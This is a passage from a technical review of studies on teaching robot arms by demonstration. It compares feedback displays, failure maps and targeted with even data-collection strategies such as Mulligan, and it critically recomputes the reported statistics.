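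A program can compute 140 paths through a flat maze without moving the robot, but a real arm took about 25 seconds to pick one plant out of a tray. Testing all 100 plants would have taken more than 40 minutes. The teacher can see only a few of these tests, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

For the second experiment, Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a horticultural site, who were familiar with plants but not with robots, and divided them into four groups of nine. Each person guided the arm by hand to remove plants and drop them in a bin. Each had three teaching sessions of up to 15 minutes and could stop whenever they were satisfied. The last two columns of the table are totals for each group.

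| Feedback during teaching | Mean efficiency | Plants the robot could not pick and had not been shown | Demonstrations that added little |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| Robot repeats the last demonstration | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Teacher chooses the tests | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |
| Five fixed tests (four corners and centre) | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |

Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration was of little use because it tested the robot only where it had just received an example. It may have helped people notice slips, since nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant, a mistake that occurred three or four times in each of the other groups. Letting people choose their own tests was little better than giving them no feedback. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalisation.

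The five fixed tests clearly improved efficiency. The paper reports a gain of about 169 per cent, but this is again a ratio, and the increase over the other groups' average of 14.0 per cent is about 68 per cent. The gain also grew with experience. The group with fixed tests did not differ significantly from the two other groups with feedback in the first session, but by the third its efficiency had reached 27.0 per cent, while the others were between 11 and 14.

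The fixed tests look worse in the column of plants the robot could not pick. Nine people taught three sessions of 100 plants each, so the totals are presumably out of 2,700. On that reading, robots taught with the fixed tests could handle about 69 per cent of the tray, compared with about 82 per cent for the group that got no feedback. People with the fixed tests wasted almost no demonstrations, but they gave too few. Sena and Howard suggest that they either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Five tests took about two minutes, so a session had room for at most seven rounds even if the demonstrations had taken no time.

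A teacher who wants a robot that can clear the whole tray might therefore not prefer the method with the highest efficiency. The fixed tests were good at showing where the next demonstration should go, but for that to produce a better robot, the tests would have to take less time or the sessions would have to be longer.

### Animated previews and written advice

An augmented-reality headset can make tests easier to run by drawing a moving, life-sized robot over the real scene. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) used one to show people what the robot had learned from a single demonstration. If someone had taught the robot to scoop from a bucket of sand, the headset could show up to four differently coloured robots at once, each applying the same scoop to a different bucket. The teacher could see whether the skill would work on those buckets before the real robot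 moved.

Before any teaching, each person listed the skills the robot would need, such as "go to the sand bucket", and a language model in the system also gave written advice on the list. A list can be too specific to reuse or too vague to teach, and it is quicker to correct before recording anything.

Moorman and colleagues tested this with 48 people in four groups, who taught a robot arm to set a table and to mix potting soil. Everyone could have the real robot replay what they had taught it. Some groups also had the animations, the written advice or both. The researchers then scored the robot on the tasks people had taught it, on new tasks, and on the original tasks with the objects moved.

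| Feedback in addition to replay | Average task completion |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Written advice | 31.3% |
| Animations | 31.9% |
| Both | 55.6% |

The combination did significantly better than each of the other conditions. Its gain over replay alone was 36 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the two separate gains added together, though this comparison is rough with 12 people per group. People with both kinds of feedback spent longer teaching than those with replay alone or with animations, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

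People with both kinds of feedback also predicted the robot's performance more accurately than those who could only replay it. The difference was significant on the new and rearranged tasks but not on the ones they had prepared for. This fits Sena and Howard's account, in which poor teaching starts with a wrong estimate of what the robot can do. It also suggests that watching a robot repeat a familiar task gives little idea of how it will do on another.

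A second model received images from the start and end of each demonstration, together with a plot of the arm's path, and generated comments on the demonstration's quality. Using it more was not associated with better results, and it sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that were not there. Moorman and colleagues therefore left it out of the system they recommend. But the group with both kinds of feedback also had this component, so nobody in the study used exactly the recommended version.

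### Three guided trials with a headset

Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, asked whether people could learn from a display of what the robot had learned and then teach well without it, or would need it every time. Twenty-four novices used a joystick to teach a robot arm to draw a path through a maze on a whiteboard. The goal was for the robot to succeed from at least 90 per cent of the 56 test points in the start zone.

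1. Everyone first taught the robot without help, then saw through a headset which test points it had learned.
2. In three guided trials, the headset showed where the next demonstration should go. Half the participants saw a heatmap of the whole start zone, and the others saw only the single highest-scoring point.
3. They taught the same task again without guidance, as a test of retention.
4. They taught a reversed version of the maze without guidance, as a test of transfer. The robot now started from one point and had to reach any of 32 points in a goal zone.

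After training, the median number of demonstrations fell from six to four in the heatmap group and from seven to four in the single-point group, while efficacy stayed about the same. Before training, 19 of the 24 people laid out a grid covering the corners and points in between, but afterwards they concentrated on the corners. The comparison between the heatmap and the single point was inconclusive.

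The paper reports that efficiency improved by 140 to 164 per cent on the same maze and by 146 to 198 per cent on the reversed one. The underlying efficiencies appear only in a graph, so the percentages can't be recomputed exactly, but the number of demonstrations gives a rough check. If efficacy did not change, going from six demonstrations to four raises efficiency by 50 per cent, to 150 per cent of the original, and going from seven to four raises it by 75 per cent, to 175 per cent. The published figures are closer to these ratios than to the increases, so they are probably ratios too, and 198 per cent would mean an increase of 98 per cent. The paper also reports that efficiency under one condition fell "by 200%", which can't be an ordinary percentage change because efficiency can't go below zero.

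Another problem with the figure of 198 per cent is that it compares the reversed maze after training with the original maze before training. The reversed maze had 32 test points instead of 56, so it may have needed fewer demonstrations anyway. Nobody taught the reversed maze before training, and no group practised without guidance. The improvement could therefore come partly from repetition, or from seeing the results of the first attempt.

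Participants were not always convinced by what they had learned. Eight of the 24 rated their performance lower after training, although it had improved overall. One had gone from 16 demonstrations to four and doubted whether four were enough. The doubt is reasonable, because demonstrations from the four corners are enough only if they are good and the learner can fill in the space between them well. A longer 2024 version of the paper describes one participant whose robot could still handle only 43 per cent of the start zone after six poor demonstrations.

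### What the "entropy" map measures

Sakr and colleagues call the score on their map information entropy, which normally measures uncertainty. To compute it, a program runs the current policy from every test point and calculates

*p* = *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*c* + *w*₃*o*

Here *d* is the distance between the end of the path and the goal, *c* is the number of points on the path that hit an obstacle, and *o* is the number outside the workspace. Each is divided by its largest value, and the *w*s are weights. The score is then built from terms of the form −*p* log *p*.

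But *p* measures how badly a path failed and is not a probability. The program has just run the policy, so the outcome is already known. The headset therefore showed failures, much like the red and green paths in the earlier maze, and the results are evidence about failure maps rather than uncertainty.

The formula can also rank failures in the wrong order. With natural logarithms, −*p* log *p* rises until *p* is about 0.37 and then falls back to zero at *p* = 1. A path that misses slightly, with *p* = 0.1, scores 0.23, while one that fails badly, with *p* = 0.8, scores 0.18, so a teacher following the highest score would choose the slight miss. The problem disappears if the weights keep *p* below 0.37, but the paper doesn't give their values. Using *p* itself as the score would avoid the problem.

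Even so, the entropy rule did well in a simulation where a program chose each new starting point by either the entropy score or Sena and Howard's 4 cm rule, then retrieved a stored demonstration from that point. The entropy rule was more efficient with demonstrations from both a motion planner and one of the researchers. The abstract gives its advantage as 210 per cent, which is ambiguous in the same way as the other figures. According to the longer version, the 4 cm rule got stuck in 61 per cent of trials, after every neighbouring point already had a demonstration. Sena and Howard had written that rule for a start zone 20 cm wide, not 45 cm as here, so the comparison partly shows that a fixed distance doesn't carry over to a larger maze.

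### What practice alone achieves

In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) gave ten novices guided practice and ten others the same amount of practice without guidance, the comparison missing from Sakr's study. They studied how to perform a demonstration, not where to add one.

The first experiments used a simulator and sets of 30 scripted demonstrations, all of them successful. In one set, the arm always approached along the same path, held the object at the same angle and moved with the same timing. A policy trained on this set grasped an object in 87.5 per cent of tests. When the path varied between demonstrations, success dropped to 10 per cent, and when the angle or the timing varied, it dropped to 2.5 per cent. A teacher who checked only whether each demonstration had worked would have seen no difference between the sets.

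The guided group then practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand, the right angle for the gripper and a bar for speed. Each group did 90 practice demonstrations. Afterwards everyone recorded new demonstrations without these cues, and the researchers trained a new policy for each person and task. A third group of ten used ARCap, an existing headset system that warns about speed, collisions and unreachable positions, and kept its warnings on while recording. The table gives the robots' success rates.

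| Task | Guided practice | Unguided practice | ARCap warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% | – |
| Lift a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Lift a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% | – |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% | 27% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Grasp around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% | – |
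| Grasp five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% | – |

Unguided practice had almost no effect on lifting the prism or the cube, so repetition alone is less likely to explain Sakr's results, although the tasks and learners were different. The guided group practised only with the prism, so their results with the cube, the bowl and the fruit show that people could apply what they learned to other objects. Their advantage lasted two months without a refresher.

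These are large effects for groups of ten, but the cues taught one style, which the researchers had already selected because it suited their learner. The study also had no group that was only told to do the task the same way every time. Cakmak and Thomaz found in 2014 that instructions help people choose better examples, so a sentence of advice might have produced some of the headset's effect.

The result doesn't conflict with the advice to spread examples out, because the two concern different kinds of variation. In the simulated sets, the arm started from random positions even when everything else was consistent. A teacher can put the cup all over the table and still reach for it the same way each time, which avoids the conflicting examples that make a policy unreliable. Demonstrations can be consistent even if they show two ways of doing the task. In the obstacle task, everyone recorded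 30 demonstrations passing on the left and 30 on the right, and the robots learned to use both routes.

The view during recording can also affect how many demonstrations succeed. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), changing how the display drew the robot's hand raised novices' successful demonstrations from 320 to 441 in 600 attempts.

### Learning from the robot's questions

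When a robot asks for particular demonstrations, the pattern of its requests shows the teacher what it has difficulty with. But constant questions can be tiresome. Sakr and colleagues, citing a 2010 study by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, say that active learning can leave people frustrated and disengaged. Choosing the order of the questions carefully might make them easier to answer and to learn from.

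*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ordering the demonstrations a robot requests. Its new method starts with the object close to the goal and moves it further away with each request. An older method, EARLY, requests demonstrations where the learner's estimates of future reward are most uncertain, so consecutive starting positions can be far apart. Twenty-six people, half with each method, used a joystick to push a simulated cube past an obstacle. They first gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, then ten that the robot requested, and then ten more from positions they chose. Finally, they taught a new version of the task with a second obstacle.

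The gradual questions were easier to answer. People failed a median of five times while giving the ten requested demonstrations, compared with 11 times for EARLY. They also understood the pattern of the questions better. Eight of 13 described it correctly, and seven said they then adopted an easy-to-hard order themselves. With EARLY, only one of 13 recognised that the robot was asking for demonstrations where its confidence was low. Reported frustration and effort did not differ significantly, and many people blamed the joystick.

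It is much less clear that the participants became better teachers. After the guided phase, the robots' median success rate was 90 per cent with the gradual method and zero with EARLY. But Hou and colleagues trained each group's policies with that group's own algorithm. When both algorithms learned this task from one expert's demonstrations, the gradual method reached 100 per cent and EARLY about 40 per cent, so much of the gap may come from the algorithms rather than the participants. The change within each group is a fairer measure. The median change was 15 percentage points for the gradual method and zero for EARLY, whose robots mostly failed whatever people showed them. Because no group practised without guidance, even the 15 points may partly reflect ordinary practice.

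These results are stronger evidence about what people notice than about how well they teach. A teacher can later imitate a sequence of requests that she recognises, but requests about isolated uncertain states give her little to imitate, even if each one is useful to the learner.

### Showing gaps in the data

All the maps so far depend on a trained policy that someone can test, but a display of coverage needs only the recordings. *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people who collect examples with a handheld gripper, before any robot is involved. The collector wears a headset, and a program compares the current gripper camera image, headset image and hand position with everything recorded so far. It displays a novelty score from 0 to 100 for each. If the scores are low, the collector can move the objects or start from another angle before recording.

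Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on data collected with and without this guidance and ran each policy 20 times on a real robot arm. In the table, the arrow goes from the success rate without guidance to the rate with it.

| Task | 100 recordings | 200 recordings | 300 recordings | 400 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 25% → 30% | 40% → 65% | 50% → 95% | 70% → 100% |
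| Sort two peppers | 0% → 0% | 10% → 50% | 15% → 60% | 50% → 75% |
| Put garlic in a drawer and close it | 0% → 0% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 50% |

The guidance added an average of 4.3 seconds per recording, and the robot reached 50 per cent success at sorting peppers with half as many recordings. The differences are large, but EgoGuide changed more than the novelty scores. It also let people start recording in the middle of a task, for example with the drawer already open. This provides more varied examples of the later steps, and the comparison of success rates does not separate the effect of these partial recordings from that of the scores. The variance of the image features rose by only 3 to 5 per cent, so the partial recordings may account for much of the benefit, especially in the longer tasks.

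Unlike a failure map, a novelty score is high for any unfamiliar scene, even one where the policy would succeed or one the robot will never encounter. A collector could raise the score by holding the gripper at an angle nobody would use. Novelty scores are most useful before there is a policy to test. Xu and colleagues don't report how many people collected the data or how experienced they were, so the study is evidence about the recordings but not about novices.

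*Making Learner Weakness Actionable for Learning from Demonstration with Novice Teachers* describes CLASP, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. CLASP divides the task into regions around the teacher's demonstrations. After each round, coloured circles on a map show which regions the teacher has covered and where the robot still fails. In principle, this helps the teacher tell whether a region is weak because it has too few examples or for another reason.

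With the same number of demonstrations, CLASP improved success by up to 20 per cent over other methods. The gain is not due to the map alone, because the system also gives the weak regions more emphasis in training. CLASP is meant to help novices, but the published summary reports results from simulated tasks and a real robot arm and mentions no trial in which novices used the map.

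## Robot trials that compare targeted with even data collection

A map of failures is useful if the demonstrations it leads to improve a real robot more than the same number collected elsewhere. Early results in simulation gave some reason to expect this. In *AdaDemo* (2024), a policy that had reached 57 per cent success on a standard set of simulated tasks gained little from many more evenly spread demonstrations, while adaptively chosen ones produced a better policy with half the data. Physical trials are harder to run well. Someone has to put the objects back by hand after every run, which limits the number of tests, and the lighting or the robot may change from day to day.

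### Most failures in a quarter of the starting positions

In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful trial comparing targeted with even data collection. They started with a policy that put a square nut on a peg in 86 per cent of simulated runs. They ran it 50 times from each of 80 starting positions, which varied the nut's location and orientation. The hardest quarter of the positions produced 95 per cent of the failures.

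These figures imply that the policy succeeded in about 47 per cent of runs from the 20 hardest positions and 99 per cent from the other 60. Some concentration of failures would appear by chance, because picking the worst 20 positions after the runs also picks unlucky ones. But if every position had the same 14 per cent failure rate, the worst 20 would hold only about 36 per cent of the failures.

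The policy's 300 training episodes had started from positions spread evenly over the whole range, so a gap in the training data does not explain the pattern. On the physical robot, the hardest starts had the object close to the robot's base and pointing towards it. From these starts, the arm had to turn the nut by pushing it with one finger before grasping it. The policy is weak in such regions because the task is difficult there, and even coverage gives a difficult region no more examples than an easy one of the same size.

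Even coverage also wastes much of the teacher's attention. If she supervises 50 runs of this policy from random starts, it fails in about seven, and only those give her something to correct. If 25 of the 50 runs instead repeat starts where the policy has just failed, it will fail again in at least half of those 25, which brings the total to about 16 failures.

### Retrying failures and filling gaps

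The method takes its name from golf, where a mulligan is a second try at a shot. It works in rounds:

1. The learning algorithm fits a policy to the human-controlled parts of all successful episodes so far.
2. The robot runs this policy without help from 50 new starting positions, and the researchers note where it fails.
3. A program plans the next supervised episodes. Up to half of them normally repeat the exact starts of failed runs.
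4. The program fills the remaining places one at a time, always with the position farthest from every start already used or chosen.
5. The teacher sets out the objects as planned, watches the policy and takes over when it goes wrong. The process then returns to step 1.

As an example of step 4, if a cup on a one-metre line started earlier episodes at 10, 40 and 90 cm, the next start is 65 cm, which is 25 cm from the nearest earlier start. The one after that is 25 cm, which is 15 cm from the nearest earlier start. The real tasks have five to seven such measurements, because two or more objects can vary in place and angle. The program therefore scales each measurement from 0 to 1 and treats angles as circular, so that 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree.

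If there are more failures than the teacher has retries for, the program first selects the runs that failed earliest in the task. A robot that never picked up the pen has more to learn from that starting position than one that carried it to the holder and missed the hole. A vision-language model judges from video how far each run got. In an audit of 19 episodes, it matched a person's judgment exactly in 12 and was within one step in 18. Its mistakes can affect which failures the teacher retries and the paper's breakdown of results by stage of the task, but not the success rates, which come from the operator's labels.

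Only retrying known failures would never uncover new ones, so the program also reserves places for gaps. Because the first round has no failures to retry, the researchers chose its demonstrations with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a space more evenly than random draws.

### Redoing the task from the failed start

A correction starts from the state the policy has reached. If the robot drops the pen on the way to the holder, the correction shows how to pick it up, although the more important lesson is how to carry it without dropping it. Ankile and colleagues therefore added the counterfactual demonstration, in which the teacher finishes the correction, puts the objects back where the failed run started, and demonstrates the whole task from there. She skips this demonstration if the policy needed only a nudge, because the correction already shows the intended movement.

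Each counterfactual demonstration counts as one episode in the budget and replaces the last gap-filling start. The teachers recorded 9 to 17 of them per 50-episode round on two tasks, and 10 to 24 per 100-episode round on the third.

Counterfactual demonstrations helped mainly in the early rounds. After one round of putting a pen in a holder, the policy trained with them succeeded in 38 per cent of tests, compared with 14 per cent for the policy trained without them. After two rounds, the rates were 47 and 48 per cent. In the task with the nut, the rates were 34 and 28 per cent after one round and 54 and 40 per cent after two, and they were similar by the third and fourth. Most of these rates are based on 50 tests each, so the first-round difference with the nut is three successes.

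Ankile and colleagues suggest that early corrections from difficult starts may show how to recover but not how to complete the task. The amount of data is another possible reason. In the first round with the pen, counterfactual demonstrations supplied just over half of the frames in which a person controlled the robot. A teacher who recorded only corrections would have produced much less human data from the same 50 episodes.

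### Three physical tasks under blinded testing

A Franka robot arm had to put a pen into a holder with about 1 mm of clearance, place a square nut on a peg, and press a rope into two clips one after the other. The starting positions varied within set areas. For example, the nut could lie at any angle in an area of 25 by 46 cm, while the peg's starting position varied within only 5 by 10 cm.

For each task, the researchers ran two collection campaigns with equal numbers of episodes. Each began with 100 demonstrations and then added five rounds of 50 supervised episodes (100 for the rope task). One campaign used HG-DAgger with random starts, and the other used Mulligan's chosen starts and counterfactual demonstrations.

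In each round of testing, all the policies faced the same 50 new starts. The operator set out the objects from a diagram, and each policy ran from that placement under an anonymous label. The labels changed at every start so that the operator did not know which policy was running. Because every policy ran at each start, any drift in lighting or motor temperature affected them all alike. To explain these precautions, the researchers cite a policy that fell from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8 on identical starts after an unrelated change to the laboratory. They also blinded the collection sessions, although a run of awkward starts could have hinted at which campaign an episode belonged to.

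The table gives success rates in the final round, with 50 tests for each figure.

| Task | Random starts | Mulligan, same learner | Mulligan with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen in holder | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Nut on peg | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Rope in two clips | 18% | 28% | 34% |

The paper's headline gains of 34, 10 and 16 percentage points compare the first column with the last, which uses different data and also adds a critic, a network that estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. The critic's training data include the failed runs that imitation discards. The robot draws 32 possible movements from the policy and makes the one with the highest score.

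The middle column uses the same learner as the first, so comparing the two comes much closer to isolating the effect of data collection. The gains are 22, 8 and 10 points, and only the first is statistically significant on its own. Combining the tests from all rounds gives firmer estimates. Mulligan's data raised average success from 34.3 to 46.0 per cent with the pen, from 40.6 to 51.4 per cent with the nut and from 11.0 to 17.0 per cent with the rope. All three of these gains are significant.

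Mulligan's data collection helped most with grasping. In early rounds, policies trained on its data grasped the pen and the nut more reliably, which fits the finding that the hardest starts were those with awkward grasps. The critic helped mainly with the final insertion.

Some differences remain even between the first two columns. With the same number of episodes, Mulligan's training data contained 19 per cent more human-controlled frames for the pen, 28 per cent more for the nut and 8 per cent more for the rope. For the pen, that is about 42 minutes of steering instead of 36, not counting the time spent putting the objects back for each counterfactual demonstration. The critic also helped control the robot during some of the later collection, so it may have influenced which mistakes the teacher saw.

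Each strategy had only one collection campaign per task and one training run per round, which creates a larger uncertainty. The significance tests account for chance variation in testing but not in collection or training, where it can be considerable. With the rope, the policy trained from random starts succeeded in 8 of 50 tests after the third round, 4 after the fourth and 9 after the fifth, although its training data grew throughout. Mulligan's policy was no better on this task in the first two rounds and did better only from the third. The results are good evidence that the whole procedure beats random starts at equal numbers of episodes, but the size of the gain on any one task is uncertain.

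### How much comes from spreading the starts evenly

Random starts are a weaker baseline than evenly spread ones because a few dozen random draws leave parts of the range uncovered. The simulator experiments, unlike the physical trials, included data collection with evenly spread starts throughout. All the policies in the next table had the same initial demonstrations, the same learner with a critic, and 100 further episodes. The figures are average success rates over five training runs, each tested from 8,000 positions.

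| Starting positions of the 100 episodes | Corrections only | With counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7% | – |
| Evenly spread | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Retried failures and filled gaps | 92.7% | 93.5% |

Moving from random to evenly spread starts added 3.9 points, and targeting added another 3.1. More than half of the advantage over random starts therefore came from better coverage, which requires no information about where the policy fails. Targeting was still worthwhile, since it reduced failures from 10.4 to 7.3 per cent of runs, nearly a third. The five training runs gave similar enough results that chance is an unlikely explanation.

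Spreading the first demonstrations evenly also helped. In the same simulated task, it raised success from 70.8 to 79.0 per cent without adding any demonstrations. In a harder version, where the nut could start over a much larger area and the peg also moved, success rose from 49.0 to 52.6 per cent. A teacher can do this with a printed list of positions before there is any policy to test.

In the harder version, the advantage over random starts with imitation alone grew from 3.3 points after the first demonstrations to 8.5 and 11.1 points after the first two rounds of supervised episodes, then fell to 7.6 points after the third. The last two figures warrant some caution because, in those rounds, the program used earlier results from the test positions to decide where to collect, and the campaign with random starts had no such information. Ankile and colleagues disclose this and found no consistent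 sign that it enlarged the gap.

Training on more data from runs that already go well can make a policy worse. When the researchers added the robot's own successful runs to the training data, the policy's success rate on the simpler task fell by 3.4 points.

### A graph of how the robot's runs unfold

Mulligan needs to know only where a failed run started. Often the useful fact is what went wrong along the way, and finding that out can mean watching hours of video. Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, turn a collection of runs into a diagram that a person can take in at a glance:

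1. At each moment of each run, a program records how the policy's own network represents the scene, and averages these records over short windows of time.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar windows from all the runs. Each group stands for one behaviour, such as reaching for a shelf.
3. The program merges neighbouring windows of the same behaviour, so that each run becomes a short sequence, for example "reach, grasp, carry, success".
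4. It draws each behaviour as a circle and connects the circles with arrows, from a common start to success or failure. Each arrow shows how often one behaviour followed another.
5. A vision-language model looks at sample images from each group and writes a caption.

A circle's size shows how many runs passed through it, and its colour shows what share of those runs succeeded. If the robot reached for a carton on the left in 24 of 60 runs and only 6 of those 24 runs succeeded, the circle for that action would be large and close to red. A poor grasp may cause a drop several steps later, so the whole path matters too. Clicking on a circle or an arrow plays video of the runs that passed through it.

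To test whether the graph leads to better decisions, Bauer and colleagues prepared three tasks on a physical robot and listed several kinds of demonstration that someone might collect next for each. They recorded 30 demonstrations of each kind, retrained the policy separately with each set and tested it 60 times. Eighteen participants studied 60 runs of each original policy and chose which kind of demonstration to collect. They saw the runs as a graph for one task and as videos for another, and picked the display they preferred for the third.

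- **Setting a table.** The robot had to place a pumpkin and then take a milk carton from a shelf. The researchers had deliberately left the carton's leftmost position out of the training data. Thirty demonstrations with the carton on the left improved the policy, while thirty with it elsewhere did not.
- **Preparing a tray.** Most failures came from grasps that needed precision, and they were slightly more common when the bowl stood on the bottom shelf. Extra demonstrations with that bowl improved the policy.
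- **Cooking.** The robot had to move a ladle, put three vegetables in a pot and close the lid. No set of demonstrations for a single step clearly helped.

The table-setting task cleanly compares targeted and untargeted data, because every retrained policy had the same 120 original demonstrations and the same number of new ones. It also favours targeting, because the researchers created the gap themselves and the original data had no examples in it. The tray task is closer to ordinary use, since the original data already covered the bottom shelf, where the grasp was harder. More examples from that shelf still helped. No option spread the 30 new demonstrations evenly across positions, so the study compares good and bad targets but does not show how even collection would perform.

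The participants found the graph much easier to use. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their effort at 38 with the graph and 61 with the videos, and they also felt less time pressure. Sixteen of the 18 chose the graph for their third task.

Participants made no better decisions with the graph than with the videos, however. Bauer and colleagues scored each choice by regret, the success rate of the best retrained policy minus that of the chosen one. Average regret was 7.9 percentage points with the graph, 0.9 more than with the videos, and the 95 per cent credible interval for the difference runs from 6.1 points less to 8.5 more. Participants' confidence was also about the same. An experienced person with time to watch 60 videos may learn as much from them as from a graph, so the graph could help more with thousands of runs, which the study did not test.

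Regret is also an imprecise measure when the options hardly differ. In the cooking task, much of the difference between a good choice and a bad one may have been due to chance in the tests. The paper does not compare the participants with someone who chooses at random, a comparison that would show how much studying the runs improved their choices.

### Choosing conditions instead of positions

A robot can also fail because the tablecloth is new or someone has moved the camera. These conditions can't be mapped as positions on the table, and they combine in far too many ways to demonstrate them all. Two methods from 2025 are designed to identify which conditions to demonstrate next.

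Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate how much more data of each kind would help. They start with a dataset in which each demonstration varies one factor, such as the lighting. They then remove all the demonstrations for one factor or pair of factors, add them back in stages, and train and test a policy at each stage. Through the resulting points they fit the curve

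success = 1 − *a*(*n* + *m*)*ᵇ*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations for that factor, *m* is the number of all the others, and *a* and *b* are fitted, with *b* negative. The error therefore falls ever more slowly as data accumulate.

Suppose a policy trained on 180 demonstrations succeeds in 52 per cent of tests, and 60 of those demonstrations vary the lighting or the tablecloth. If removing those 60 lowers success to 40 per cent, the curve predicts about 62 per cent after 100 more of the same kind are added. If removing 60 demonstrations with different camera angles and stray objects instead lowers success only to 48 per cent, their curve is flatter and predicts about 56 per cent after 100 more. The method therefore uses the whole budget to collect demonstrations that vary the lighting or the tablecloth.

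The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones in five simulated tasks. The table gives the average success rate after 20 or 100 new demonstrations.

| Where the new demonstrations went | 20 more | 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with the steepest predicted curve | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal shares for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Targeting the worst factor did better on average than collecting equal shares, but its results were erratic. In one version of a task where the robot pulls a cube with a tool, it reached 62.5 per cent after 100 new demonstrations, compared with 78.5 per cent for equal shares. This agrees with the error-by-region calculation, in which adding an example to the region with the highest error does not always reduce total error most.

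Each policy was tested in at least 3,000 simulated trials, but more testing cannot remove the noise that comes from training. In another version of the cube task, 100 evenly shared demonstrations led to a lower success rate than 20 did. A difference of a few points on a single task is therefore weak evidence that one way of collecting data is better.

On a physical robot, the method beat existing collection strategies by up to 26 percentage points. Each policy was tested only 12 to 20 times, so a 25-point lead in folding a towel amounts to three more successful folds out of 12. When the task was putting a computer mouse in a drawer, a curve fitted to at most 60 demonstrations closely predicted success with 80 and with 160, which is some evidence that the curves reflect how success changes with more demonstrations.

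The budget in these comparisons covers only demonstrations, not the work of deciding where to collect them. With six factors in three pairs, the method needs around ten or twelve trained policies, and testing each one roughly 15 times takes more than 150 robot runs. Recording 20 more demonstrations would take a small fraction of that time. Zha and colleagues therefore tried a version that doesn't run the trained policies on the robot. It measures how similar photographs of the new conditions are to the training images, as the policy's network represents them. In three simulated tasks with 20 new demonstrations, this version reached 71, 45 and 74 per cent, compared with 62, 46 and 76 per cent for the full method.

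Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, also avoid robot tests, and they do not need to create the new conditions physically. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses before they cause trouble. An image-editing model changes ordinary camera images from the robot, for example by making the lighting blue or adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model then discards edits that do not match the request.

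The program then measures, in the policy's internal representation, how far each edited image is from the training images, and flags those beyond a threshold. It sets the threshold so that it flags ordinary images at the policy's normal failure rate. The grasping policies in the study succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, so the program flagged about 35 per cent of ordinary images. If it flags 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light, it predicts 20 per cent success under blue light.

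More than 500 physical trials under 12 changed conditions tested these predictions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. The predicted ranking was mostly right, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with the actual ranking. Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

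Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a different table height and a blue table surface. After further training, the first policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under other lights and backgrounds for which they had collected no demonstrations.

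This shows that the new data helped but not that choosing the worst conditions helped, because no other policy received 300 demonstrations from evenly chosen conditions. The missing comparison matters more because the policy also improved under colours with no new demonstrations. If training under blue light improves the policy under red, then training under red might have improved it under blue, and an even mixture might have done as well. Multiples also look large when the starting rate is low, since a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a doubling.

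### When targeting does not help

Targeting helps little if failures are spread evenly. The policy that failed in 14 per cent of runs would then fail in about seven of any 50 supervised episodes, whether they repeated old failures or started somewhere new. Targeting one step of a long task would also help little if every step failed equally often. Suppose cooking has five steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, so it completes 59 per cent of its runs. Demonstrations that made one step perfect would raise this only to 66 per cent, a difference that 60 tests can easily miss. The real failure rates of the steps may have been less equal, but rates like these would explain why no single choice clearly helped.

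Zha and colleagues found the same with conditions. In a simulated task of putting a toy tomato on a plate, all the factors mattered about equally. Dividing 20 new demonstrations among them in proportion to predicted gain led to 67.5 per cent success, compared with 62.0 per cent when all 20 went to the leading pair. They recommend concentrating the budget only if one curve clearly stands out.

A region can also stop being the best target as data accumulate. When Zha and colleagues doubled the starting dataset for inserting a peg from 150 to 300 demonstrations, equal shares led to higher success rates than the leading pair: 64.2 against 58.4 per cent after 20 new demonstrations, and 52.5 against 49.3 per cent after 100. Similar tests with another version of the task gave mixed results, and success often fell as data increased, so these experiments do not establish how much data is too much.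 They show why a plan made at the start needs checking. Mulligan tests each new policy before choosing more starts, while the scaling-curve method allocates the whole budget from one forecast.

A teacher may also target the wrong failure. In the table-setting task, extra demonstrations with the carton in the middle of the shelf were correct and consistent, but they did not help the policy when the carton was on the left. Even specialists find it difficult to guess the cause of failure in advance. For the rope task, Ankile and colleagues wrote down eight possible measures of how hard a start would be, and none predicted failure consistently. Before the fifth round, they finally found one that fitted the earlier runs, which was how sharply the rope's path bent at the first clip. The policies had succeeded in 17.6 per cent of runs where the path was straightest and in 2.5 per cent where it bent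 most sharply. A teacher who repeats starts that have already failed does not need to work out the cause first.

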